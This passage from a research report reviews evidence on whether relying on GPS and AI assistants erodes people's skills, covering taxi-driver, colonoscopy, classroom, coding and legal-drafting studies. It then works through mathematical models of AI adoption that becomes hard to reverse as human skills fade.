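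The follow-up handles the problem better because it adjusts for how well people did at the start. However, people may have used GPS more because their navigation was already getting worse. Dahmani and Bohbot looked for this by comparing GPS use with changes in self-rated sense of direction. The correlation was 0.29, but the interval ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, strongly positive or zero.

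Larger surveys don't establish the direction of cause either. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) studied 249 people in *How is GPS used?* and found that those who depended more on GPS navigated worse, rated their sense of direction lower and felt more anxious about finding their way. Any of these could be a cause or a result of GPS use. Participants also said they used GPS most often to estimate journey times and traffic, which few people could do well unaided. Someone who uses the app on every commute may therefore be delegating very little navigation.

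*GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities* (Ruginski, Creem-Regehr and colleagues, 2019) presents a statistical model in which long-term GPS use weakens the ability to rotate objects mentally and imagine other viewpoints, which in turn makes it harder to learn new places. But people who were always bad at mental rotation might also use GPS more, and it is hard to distinguish between these explanations with a model fitted to a single survey.

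Some studies find no link between GPS use and measured navigation ability. *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Yavuz, PsyPost) reports that people who relied heavily on GPS were no worse at finding their way in new places with a map. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) found that healthy older people who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests. These people may have chosen GPS because they lacked confidence. They also learned to navigate before GPS was common, so any harm might fall mainly on people who never had to learn. *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?* (He, Protzko and colleagues, 2021) raised that concern after a survey of 1,065 adults of all ages, though young and old people differ in many other ways.

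Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) came closer to an experiment on long-term use in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*. For about three months, 17 people used GPS in smart glasses while 16 others walked without GPS. The researchers tested both groups in a virtual city before and after, and found no harm to the GPS group's ability to navigate. Assignment wasn't random, since it depended partly on who was willing to wear the device. The GPS group also averaged only 33 hours of use, so the study can't rule out a slow decline over years.

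Habitual users might also do worse because of how they use the app during a test, even if their ability is intact. In *Habitual Use of Navigation Systems Impairs Spatial Learning Depending on Navigation Strategy*, Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant (2026) had 45 people walk two routes on three days, either with a mobile map or following an experimenter. Habitual users learned the overall layout less well only if they had the mobile map. A general loss of ability should have shown up in both conditions, although 45 people is a small sample for comparing subgroups. In another survey, *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) found that people who used GPS to orient themselves scored higher on a map task.

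### Taxi drivers in Beijing and London

Taxi drivers are a good test of whether long experience protects a skill. *How Do In-Car Navigation Aids Impair Expert Navigators' Spatial Learning Ability?* (Ying, Dong and Fabrikant, 2024) compared 24 male taxi drivers in Beijing who averaged about 21 years in the job. Eleven used navigation only when they felt they needed it, averaging 1.7 hours a day, and 13 preferred to keep it on, averaging 5.5 hours. All watched videos of two drives through Modena, Italy, then tried to recognise scenes, remember the turns and sketch the routes.

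| Task | Low dependence | High dependence | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising scenes, route 1 / route 2 | 77% / 90% | 66% / 79% | 13% |
| Remembering turns, route 1 / route 2 | 84% / 89% | 75% / 78% | 6% |

Only the difference in recognising scenes was statistically significant. Ying and colleagues concluded that dependence on navigation aids had impaired memory for landmarks but not for routes. But the gaps in percentage points were nearly the same for both tasks, and the scores for turns varied more, so the study doesn't show that route memory was unaffected. On the sketch maps, the high-dependence group did significantly worse on distances but not on directions or overall accuracy.

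Eye-tracking showed no difference in how the two groups looked at the videos. Electrical recordings suggested that the high-dependence drivers' brains were working harder, which the researchers interpreted as difficulty storing what they saw.

The drivers chose how much to use navigation, so those with poorer memories may have used it more. The two groups rated their sense of direction similarly, but that is only weak evidence against this possibility, for the same reason as in Montreal. The high-dependence group was also about four years older on average, which could affect memory. The result is consistent with skill loss in experts, but it doesn't establish that GPS caused it.

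To get a licence, London's taxi drivers have to pass an exam called "the Knowledge", which requires them to navigate the city without any aid. Maguire and colleagues (2000) found that licensed drivers had a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain important for spatial memory, than other people. Their intensive training probably explains the difference, though people with unusually good spatial memory may also be more likely to qualify.

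This finding is about what exceptional training may add, though writers on GPS often cite it as a warning. It doesn't show that ordinary drivers who stop reading maps will fall below their starting level. Brain scans of people following directions can't show lasting harm either. In a 2017 study by Javadi and colleagues, the hippocampus was less active when people followed instructions through a film simulation than when they chose their own way. Hugo Spiers, one of the researchers, compared learning London's streets to bodybuilding. In The Drive's *Study using GPS navigation switches off brain makes you stupid*, he says the findings show only that people who rely on satnav aren't exercising those parts of the brain.

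### A skill that nobody has to keep

By early 2019, navigation apps had more than 300 million monthly users in China alone, according to *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?* This didn't require a social tipping cascade, because an app is useful to a driver even if nobody else has one, so many people's adoption thresholds were probably close to zero. But widespread use can make it harder to go without an app. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* (2026) notes that printed maps have largely fallen out of everyday use. A host who assumes that every guest has an app may also stop giving directions.

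Users would have trouble noticing a decline. A driver whose app works every day never finds out how well they would find their way without it, and the mismatch between self-ratings and maze scores suggests that people judge their own navigation skill poorly. Most app failures also do little harm. A driver whose phone dies can ask for directions or follow road signs, so letting the skill fade may be sensible.

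That isn't true everywhere. Dahmani and Bohbot cite work by the anthropologists Aporta and Higgs on the Inuit, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and stars. In the Canadian Arctic, the direct route shown by GPS may be unsafe, and a traveller who can't navigate without the device could die if it breaks. If many people lost GPS at once, for example because satellite signals were jammed, they would also have fewer skilled people to ask for help.

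Almost nothing is known about whether people regain spatial skill after they stop using GPS. In Krakauer's model, skill returns only after availability falls well below the level that caused the loss, but a test that raises and then lowers availability in the same people has been proposed and not yet run. Fajnerová and colleagues' study offers weak evidence at most. Participants who walked without GPS for three months, and were encouraged to explore new places, did not improve significantly more than the GPS group, but they may not have had any loss to recover from. A better trial would recruit a few hundred habitual GPS users, randomly assign half of them to navigate unaided for several months, and test everyone in an unfamiliar town before and after.

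## What AI assistance has done to skills so far

A randomized trial of a kind nobody has run for GPS would best show whether AI weakens people's skills. Researchers would test a few hundred workers without AI, give AI to a random half, and test everyone again without it a year later. They would then take the AI away and run a final test some months later.

Suppose experienced radiologists score 80 out of 100 at the start. A year later, the group that used AI averages 70 when working without it, while the control group has slipped to 78, perhaps because the new scans are harder. Using AI has lowered scores by about 8 points, though without a control group the loss would appear to be 10. If the AI group scores 77 after three months of unaided work, most of the loss was temporary.

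The control group matters even more in studies of trainees. Suppose trainees start with a score of 40, and a year later those who trained alone score 70 while those who trained with AI score 55. A before-and-after study of the AI group would show a 15-point gain, but would miss that they learned only half as much as they would have without AI.

A low score can also come from low effort that day. Someone who has just lost a helpful assistant may not try hard on a tedious test, but would still do so when operating on a patient. Researchers could check for this by paying for correct answers or repeating the test a day later.

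In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) sets a similar standard and adds that tests should include unfamiliar problems. Fan also points out that AI companies' records of millions of conversations show what people produce with AI, but not what they can do without it. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) describe another risk for medical trainees, "mis-skilling", in which they acquire a faulty skill that looks like real learning.

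Surveys of workers don't meet any part of this standard. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Lenharo cites one in which 70% of American nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey is good evidence that they are worried, but it doesn't show whether the worry is justified, because people are poor judges of their own skills, as the studies of pilots and drivers suggested.

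### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The colonoscopy study mentioned at the start of this report is the best-known evidence that AI has made professionals worse at their jobs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after.

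The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

Less active searching is a more likely explanation than lack of practice, because the doctors still did almost as many examinations without AI as before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such software become less focused and feel less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. If this is what happened, the doctors carried a bad habit over to days without AI, and a bad habit may be easier to fix than a forgotten skill.

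The doctors' skills may not have declined at all. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

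Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that AI was partly making up for weaker human performance. But the rate could also have fallen because the later patients had fewer adenomas. Data from a few similar centres without the software would have helped to settle this, since their detection rates should have fallen too if the patients were the cause.

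Much of the decline came from a few doctors. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the fourteen male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they started highest. Some of that drop is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

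Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) summarise another criticism in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which did not fall. This seems to me the weakest objection, because a less attentive doctor would probably miss small growths first.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested in a letter to the journal that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may move their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They called this "skill reallocation" and argued that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and said better trials should determine whether the effect is real.

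The nearest thing to a replication did not find a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

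| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the difference almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three doctors with fairly low detection rates did only a few examinations in the last period, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so they narrowly rule out a decline as large as the Polish one.

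Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because they tested doctors after AI was withdrawn, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. This is plausible, but they didn't test anyone without AI during the middle period, so they never observed a loss from which the doctors could have recovered. The experienced doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it. They may have mostly ignored it, in which case we wouldn't expect their performance to drop once it was withdrawn.

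A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed one Japanese centre for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. It also found no decline in detection in the other rooms, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system. Doctors also tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a modest loss of skill.

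Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team attributed the gap to unmeasured differences between patients, since these cancers were large and easy to see. This disagreement is about how well doctors work with AI, so it has little bearing on their fallback skill.

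*Augmentation or erosion?* searched the literature on AI and clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Given the Norwegian and Japanese results, that study is a good reason to run a randomised trial but a poor basis for predicting how AI will affect other doctors' skills.

### Students who practised with AI

The evidence is stronger that people can fail to learn when AI does their practice for them. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised maths in the ordinary way, some used an open chatbot based on GPT-4, and some used a guided tutor based on the same model that gave hints instead of solutions.

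During practice, students using the chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the tutor group scored about the same. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools successful.

The chatbot students may well have known more maths after the exam than before the experiment, so their result is a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill. Students who used the tutor more than doubled their practice scores but showed no clear advantage in the exam. The tutor avoided the chatbot's harm, but the experiment gives schools no reason to expect students to learn more maths with the tutor than through ordinary practice.

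Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among professionals. They asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, as Lenharo reports. The AI group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill that people who delegate programming to AI need to check the result. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster at the task. The study came from Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and had no commercial reason to want this result.

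The quiz came straight after the task, so the engineers might have caught up later. In a randomised trial of 120 students (Barcaui, 2025), those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied traditionally. A gap after six weeks is unlikely to be due to the students' mood on the day.

Fan also describes a much larger study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), who analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI could do for them. Their scores on these problems fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. Students delegating their homework to AI would push the two scores in opposite directions, but few of the other changes affecting students in those years would.

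### Giving up sooner

People can also do worse without AI after only a few minutes of using it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions. The control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems, which they could solve or skip:

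| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group / control | Skipped, AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people using a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often the groups skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance.

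These results don't show skill loss, because people don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had just practised on eleven or twelve fraction problems, which probably helped them. Participants also earned the same amount whether they answered correctly, answered wrongly or didn't try. Liu and colleagues think instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. If this effect lasted, it would give people another reason to keep delegating, but the researchers tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether it lasts even an hour.

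In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. The 37 people who reported not using the AI at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group. Not using the AI couldn't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had similar scores on the earlier test. The people who asked for hints may have differed from the others in the same way, so their higher score doesn't show that asking for hints protected them.

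A well-known experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) also mostly measured effort during the task. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used a language model. In the first session, 83% of these users couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written. But failing to remember an essay that a machine wrote doesn't show that a person has lost the ability to write one. Margondai and colleagues call the study "suggestive at most" and note that a published comment has criticised its analysis.

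### People who got better

In other studies, people improved with AI and kept the improvement. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-service agents whose company introduced an AI that suggested replies during live chats. With the AI, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. According to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), the gain was 30% for the least skilled and least experienced agents, while the most skilled worked only a little faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

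When the AI went down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the company's best ones. Agents seem to have learned from the AI's suggestions.

This evidence comes from one company and one kind of work, and the outages were not a randomised test. It also doesn't show how agents would perform after months without the AI. But it counts against the idea that every tool that supplies answers makes its users less capable.

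The trial closest to the ideal design involved 133 American patent lawyers. Autor and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned them to draft patents with or without AI, shortly after they joined and again three months later, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that on a later task without AI, the AI group scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the control group. A gain of that size would move an average lawyer ahead of about 63% of the control group.

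The benefit went to the senior lawyers, whose advantage was 0.45 standard deviations. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, reports that the juniors showed no average gain but had more good scores and more poor ones than juniors in the control group. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. This is awkward for employers because AI improved the juniors' drafts the most while they had it. Google also had an interest in the outcome. The registry entry lists the company's aim of acquiring users as one reason the AI group was twice as large as the control group.

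Law students have done well too. Midwest Frontier AI describes a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota in which about 100 students used Google's Gemini either from the start of a legal task or only for final editing. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI to pull together legal materials were later better at applying the rules without it, though the researchers had wondered whether they would struggle. If the students could still consult what they had written with AI, some of the advantage may have come from having better notes.

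Fan describes two more positive results. In a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them. The participants improved by almost one standard deviation, a very large effect for a training programme.

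Two meta-analyses of calculator use in classrooms, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), covered 79 and 54 studies. Margondai and colleagues report that pupils who used calculators got better at both calculating and solving problems, although many parents and teachers had expected calculators to ruin arithmetic. These results tell us about fallback skill only where pupils took the tests without a calculator. Teachers can also insist that pupils learn to multiply before using one, whereas nobody supervises most people's use of a chatbot. Still, the results are evidence against the view that AI will weaken every skill it is used for.

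### Whether the user still does the thinking

A plausible explanation for these mixed results is that people learn only when they do the thinking themselves. The guided tutor gave hints, so students still had to find the solution. The engineers who asked the AI to explain things still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored much lower. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, people who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, and those who used it to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had it.

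Only the comparison between the tutor and the chatbot used random assignment. In the other cases, people chose how to use the AI, and a curious person is more likely both to ask for an explanation and to remember it. Even the tutor experiment randomised which software people used, not how they thought while using it. Fan notes that someone can read hints passively or work carefully through a complete answer, and therefore regards the proposed explanation for these results as a strong candidate that nobody has yet established.

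Some results, however, favor giving learners less restricted or more direct AI help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) compared types of AI feedback among 329 students over a semester. Students who got direct suggestions were about three times as likely to revise their work as those who got only questions to reflect on. Novices often didn't know what to do with the questions, and being asked to think more only helps learners who are able to do so.

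The effect on skills also depends on which part of the thinking the AI takes over. Yao describes research on chess players by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in which training with a chess computer raised ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, so the player still had to choose every move. Similarly, a pupil who uses a calculator to work out the area of a garden still has to realise that area means length times width. But if the lesson is about multiplication, the calculator does the part the pupil was meant to practise. The same AI could therefore help a senior lawyer who already knows how to draft a patent learn refinements, but give a junior a good draft without teaching them how to write one.

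Feedback probably helps as well. A customer-service agent who sends a suggested reply sees at once whether the customer calms down, whereas a student who copies a solution finds out only that it was correct. Tsipursky suggests this as one reason the agents learned and the maths students didn't, but no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

People may also use AI differently if they know they will later have to work without it. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, looking for signs of AI use such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, by about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also qualified for major contests that ban AI, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Among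 users who started in the AI era and reached one of these contests, those whose practice shifted most towards these signs of AI use tended to be on higher-scoring teams.

Yao thinks the qualifying rounds filtered out people who had let AI do their practice. The prospect of those rounds may also have encouraged serious competitors to use AI to learn. The evidence is indirect, because Yao couldn't see who used AI, and the shift in practice didn't closely match the release of ChatGPT or of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. But it suggests that employers could take an inexpensive precaution by telling trainees that they will regularly have to do the work without AI, and then testing them.

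### Loss over years, and recovery

The main studies differ a lot in what they are able to show:

| Study | Control group without AI | When people worked without AI | What a decline or gap could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, colonoscopy | None | On AI-free days, within about three months | Skill loss or low effort |
| Pedersen and colleagues, colonoscopy | None | In the months after AI was removed | Skill loss |
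| Okumura and colleagues, colonoscopy | None, since the same doctors used both kinds of room | Throughout three years | Skill loss or low effort |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer service | Not randomised | During outages | Skill loss or failure to learn |
| Autor and colleagues, patent lawyers | Randomised | After about three months | Skill loss in seniors, failure to learn in juniors |
| Bastani and colleagues, maths | Randomised | In an exam after the practice period | Failure to learn |
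| Barcaui, students | Randomised | 45 days later | Failure to learn |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | Randomised | Straight after the task | Failure to learn |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions and reading | Randomised | Straight after 10 to 15 minutes of use | Low effort or missed practice |

The randomised experiments are mostly about learning, and the studies of experienced workers mostly lack a control group. So there is fairly good evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new, but much weaker evidence that it erodes skills experts already have. In the radiology department from the first section, the concern that trainees will never learn to read X-rays alone is better supported than the concern that consultants will lose some of their skill.

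None of these studies followed people for years with a control group. In the closest case, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied accountants who had relied for more than a decade on older automated software that did not use AI. Lenharo reports that when the software was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This makes long-term skill loss from AI quite plausible. But to find out how much of the accountants' loss the software caused, researchers would have to compare them with others who had kept doing the tasks by hand.

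A long trial of AI would be hard to run. After five years, the model participants started with would be obsolete, and few employers would agree to keep half their staff from using AI for that long. An employer could instead have each person do a few randomly chosen tasks without AI, and see whether their skills decline more on the tasks they delegate than on the ones they still do themselves.

Even less is known about how skills recover, which matters most for whether people can go back to working without AI. If doctors regain their skills after a month of unaided work, a hospital could drop its AI supplier by paying for some overtime and a few temporary staff, but it may never be able to afford a recovery that takes two years. Hospitals that are already retiring AI tools could measure recovery cheaply by testing their doctors on old scans with known diagnoses just before the switch-off,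 and on a new set every month afterwards.

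## Models of adoption that is hard to undo

Nobody has followed people long enough to see whether a whole profession could become unable to stop using AI. Mathematical models can show what would have to be true about earnings, forgetting and relearning for that to happen, though they can't settle whether it could. Researchers published at least six such models in 2026. In most of them, people who delegate a task get worse at it and then have more reason to delegate it.

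### A loop between skill and earnings

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, by Giacomo Frigerio and colleagues, describes a large group of people, such as freelance logo designers, who repeatedly choose between working alone and working with AI. A designer with skill s, which is at most 1, earns bₕ × s by working alone, so bₕ is what a fully skilled designer earns. A designer who uses AI earns bₐ − cx, whatever their skill, where bₐ is the value of AI-assisted work when hardly anyone else uses AI, x is the share of designers who use it, and c is the cost of crowding. Crowding lowers earnings because AI-assisted logos tend to look alike, and clients pay less for a logo that resembles everybody else's.

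A designer's skill moves towards 1 when they work alone and towards a floor, η (eta), when they use AI. This floor is the skill they keep however long they delegate. Now and then, each designer compares earnings with a randomly chosen colleague. The more the colleague earns, the more likely the designer is to copy their way of working. A few designers also switch at random.

In the simplest version of the model, everybody has the average skill. If a share x of designers uses AI for a long time, average skill settles at 1 − (1−η)x, because some people are heading for 1 and the rest for η. Working alone then pays bₕ[1 − (1−η)x]. Subtracting this from bₐ − cx gives the advantage of using AI:

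bₐ − bₕ + Γx, where Γ = bₕ(1−η) − c

As adoption rises from nobody to everybody, lost skill lowers unaided earnings by bₕ(1−η), and crowding lowers AI-assisted earnings by c. If Γ (gamma) is negative, crowding has the larger effect, so each new user makes AI less attractive to the next person. If Γ is positive, lost skill has the larger effect, so each new user makes AI more attractive relative to working unaided, even though both ways of working pay less than before.

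Frigerio and colleagues set bₕ at 1, η at 0 and c at 0.25 in their main example, so Γ is 0.75. Suppose bₐ is 0.6. When nobody uses AI, working alone has a payoff of 1, so a designer who tries AI soon gives it up. When everybody uses AI, crowding reduces its payoff to 0.35, but working alone has a payoff of 0 because nobody can do it any more. Both situations are stable, which is called bistability, although the designers' payoff is nearly three times as high without AI. The two ways of working have equal payoffs at 53% adoption. This is the tipping point, and the outcome depends on which side of it a group starts.

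Without random switching, both outcomes are stable whenever bₐ lies between bₕη + c and bₕ, which is between 0.25 and 1 in this example. Random switching narrows this range because some people keep trying the less popular option. With a little random switching, few designers use AI until bₐ reaches about 0.925, and then nearly all of them do. If bₐ later falls, perhaps because the supplier raises its prices, they keep using AI until bₐ drops to about 0.325, and this gap between the two thresholds is the hysteresis.

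Skill loss can also do harm when AI starts out more valuable than expert work. Suppose bₐ is 1.1. If skills never faded, adoption would settle at 40%, where crowding has reduced earnings from using AI to 1, and everyone would earn 1. But if skills fade to nothing, unaided earnings drop as adoption grows, and everyone ends up using AI and earning 0.85.

### Tracking each person's own skill

The simple version is flawed because it makes a designer who has never used AI less skilled whenever other designers start using it. Frigerio and colleagues therefore also simulated thousands of people who each had their own skill level. In this simulation, those who work without AI are better than average, and AI has to compete with them rather than with the average designer.

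How much this matters depends on how long people stick with one way of working. Frigerio and colleagues divide that time by the half-life of an unused skill and multiply by 0.69 to get a ratio they call ρ (rho). If designers stay with AI for about nine months at a time and an unused skill halves in six months, ρ is about 1. The feedback from lost skill is divided by 1 + ρ, so Γ becomes bₕ(1−η)/(1+ρ) − c. When ρ is 1, Γ drops from 0.75 to 0.25.

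The group now adopts AI when bₐ reaches 0.96 and stops using it when bₐ falls to 0.79. AI has to lose only 18% of its value before people go back, compared with 65% in the simple version. If ρ rises above about 2.8, the hysteresis disappears. A model that uses only average skill can therefore greatly exaggerate lock-in, especially in trades where people rarely change how they work.

The disadvantage of rarely switching between working with AI and working alone is that people's skills become more unequal. In three simulations, about 40% of people used AI and average skill was about 0.6. Most people had middling skill when they switched often, but with rare switching they split into experts and people who could hardly do the work alone. To prevent that split, an employer could rotate staff in and out of AI-assisted work, but frequent switching also strengthens the feedback that causes lock-in.

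More varied AI output would improve the product but also make adoption harder to undo. If AI companies made their designs less alike, the crowding penalty c would fall. In the version with individual skills, reducing c from 0.25 to 0.10 barely changes when people adopt AI, but they don't go back until bₐ falls to 0.65 instead of 0.79.

### How a lone holdout could start a return

Renaud Lambiotte's *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* uses a similar model to study how a population that already relies on AI could return to working without it. Lambiotte first removes crowding and random switching from the model and sets the value of fully skilled unaided work at 1.

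Experts then adopt AI only if its payoff is greater than 1. Skill loss doesn't affect this decision, because the first person to try AI compares it with work by people who still have all their skill.

Going back to unaided work, by contrast, has to start with a holdout, someone who stops using AI while everyone else continues. Holdouts begin with almost no skill and earn almost nothing. They improve the longer they persist, but they keep meeting AI users who earn more, and at any moment they may give up and copy one. Some AI users copy a holdout instead, also starting with almost no skill. Unaided work spreads if each holdout converts more than one AI user, on average, before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than what AI users earn.

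With the default values, holdouts can start a return to expert work only if AI is worth less than 0.32, about a third of what expert work is worth. Lambiotte checked this by adding 20 holdouts to simulated populations of 10,000 AI users. The holdouts' chance of starting a return fell to zero as AI's value rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold for returning rises to 0.49. The speed at which skills erode doesn't affect this threshold, because the people who would have to return have already lost all their skill. It does affect how easily the population tips towards AI. When AI is worth 0.6, the tipping point is at 71% adoption if skills erode half as fast as people relearn them, 59% if the speeds are equal, and 48% if skills erode twice as fast. These figures apply once skills have had time to adjust to how people work.

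Adoption and average skill together don't determine where a population ends up. Lambiotte simulated populations in which 70% of people used AI and average skill was 0.6. When the non-users were mostly skilled, the population went back to unaided work. When the skill belonged mostly to AI users, the population ended up relying on AI entirely. In these runs, a non-user's skill influenced the outcome about three times as much as the same amount of skill in an AI user, because AI users' skill kept fading.

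### A temporary discount with permanent effects

A temporary advantage can be enough to lock people into using AI. Lambiotte simulated populations in which few people used AI and its value was 0.6, then raised that value to 1.2 for a while, as a supplier might by cutting the price, and returned it to 0.6. At each decision, people had a 2% chance of picking a way of working at random.

Lambiotte ran 20 simulations for each length of discount. When the discount lasted 15 time units, none of the populations stayed with AI after it ended. With 16 units, 30% stayed, and with 17, all did. People in the populations that stayed faced the same choice as before the discount, but they had lost the skill that used to make working alone worthwhile.

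If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 16 time units is nearly four months. That figure depends too much on the model's assumptions to be used for planning a sales campaign or a regulation. With a 0.5% chance of a random choice, the critical length rises to about 24 time units, because there are fewer early users to copy. It also rises to about 37 if skills erode a quarter as fast, and falls to about 11 if they erode four times as fast. The model is more useful for showing that a short trial of AI may be easy to reverse while a slightly longer one isn't, even if the adoption figures don't look alarming on the last day of the discount.

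### Adding conformity

People in both models copy those who are more successful rather than the majority. When AI is popular, a designer who works alone meets many AI users, but there are also many AI users who might meet a designer who works alone. The two kinds of meeting happen equally often, so popularity by itself gives AI no advantage. These models therefore can't be used to study what conformity would add.

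The extension that follows is the present author's own. It comes from neither paper, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose people get an extra κ(2x−1) from using AI, where κ (kappa) is the strength of conformity. This is a penalty of κ when nobody else uses AI, nothing when half do and a bonus of κ when everyone does. Without crowding, skill erosion or random switching, and with bₕ equal to 1, the advantage of using AI is

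bₐ − 1 + κ(2x−1)

If people feel no pressure to conform (κ = 0), they adopt AI when bₐ rises above 1 and drop it when bₐ falls below 1, so there is no hysteresis. If κ is 0.2, nobody adopts AI until bₐ rises above 1.2, because the first adopter would be the odd one out. Once everyone uses AI, the first person to leave would be the odd one out, so nobody leaves until bₐ falls below 0.8.

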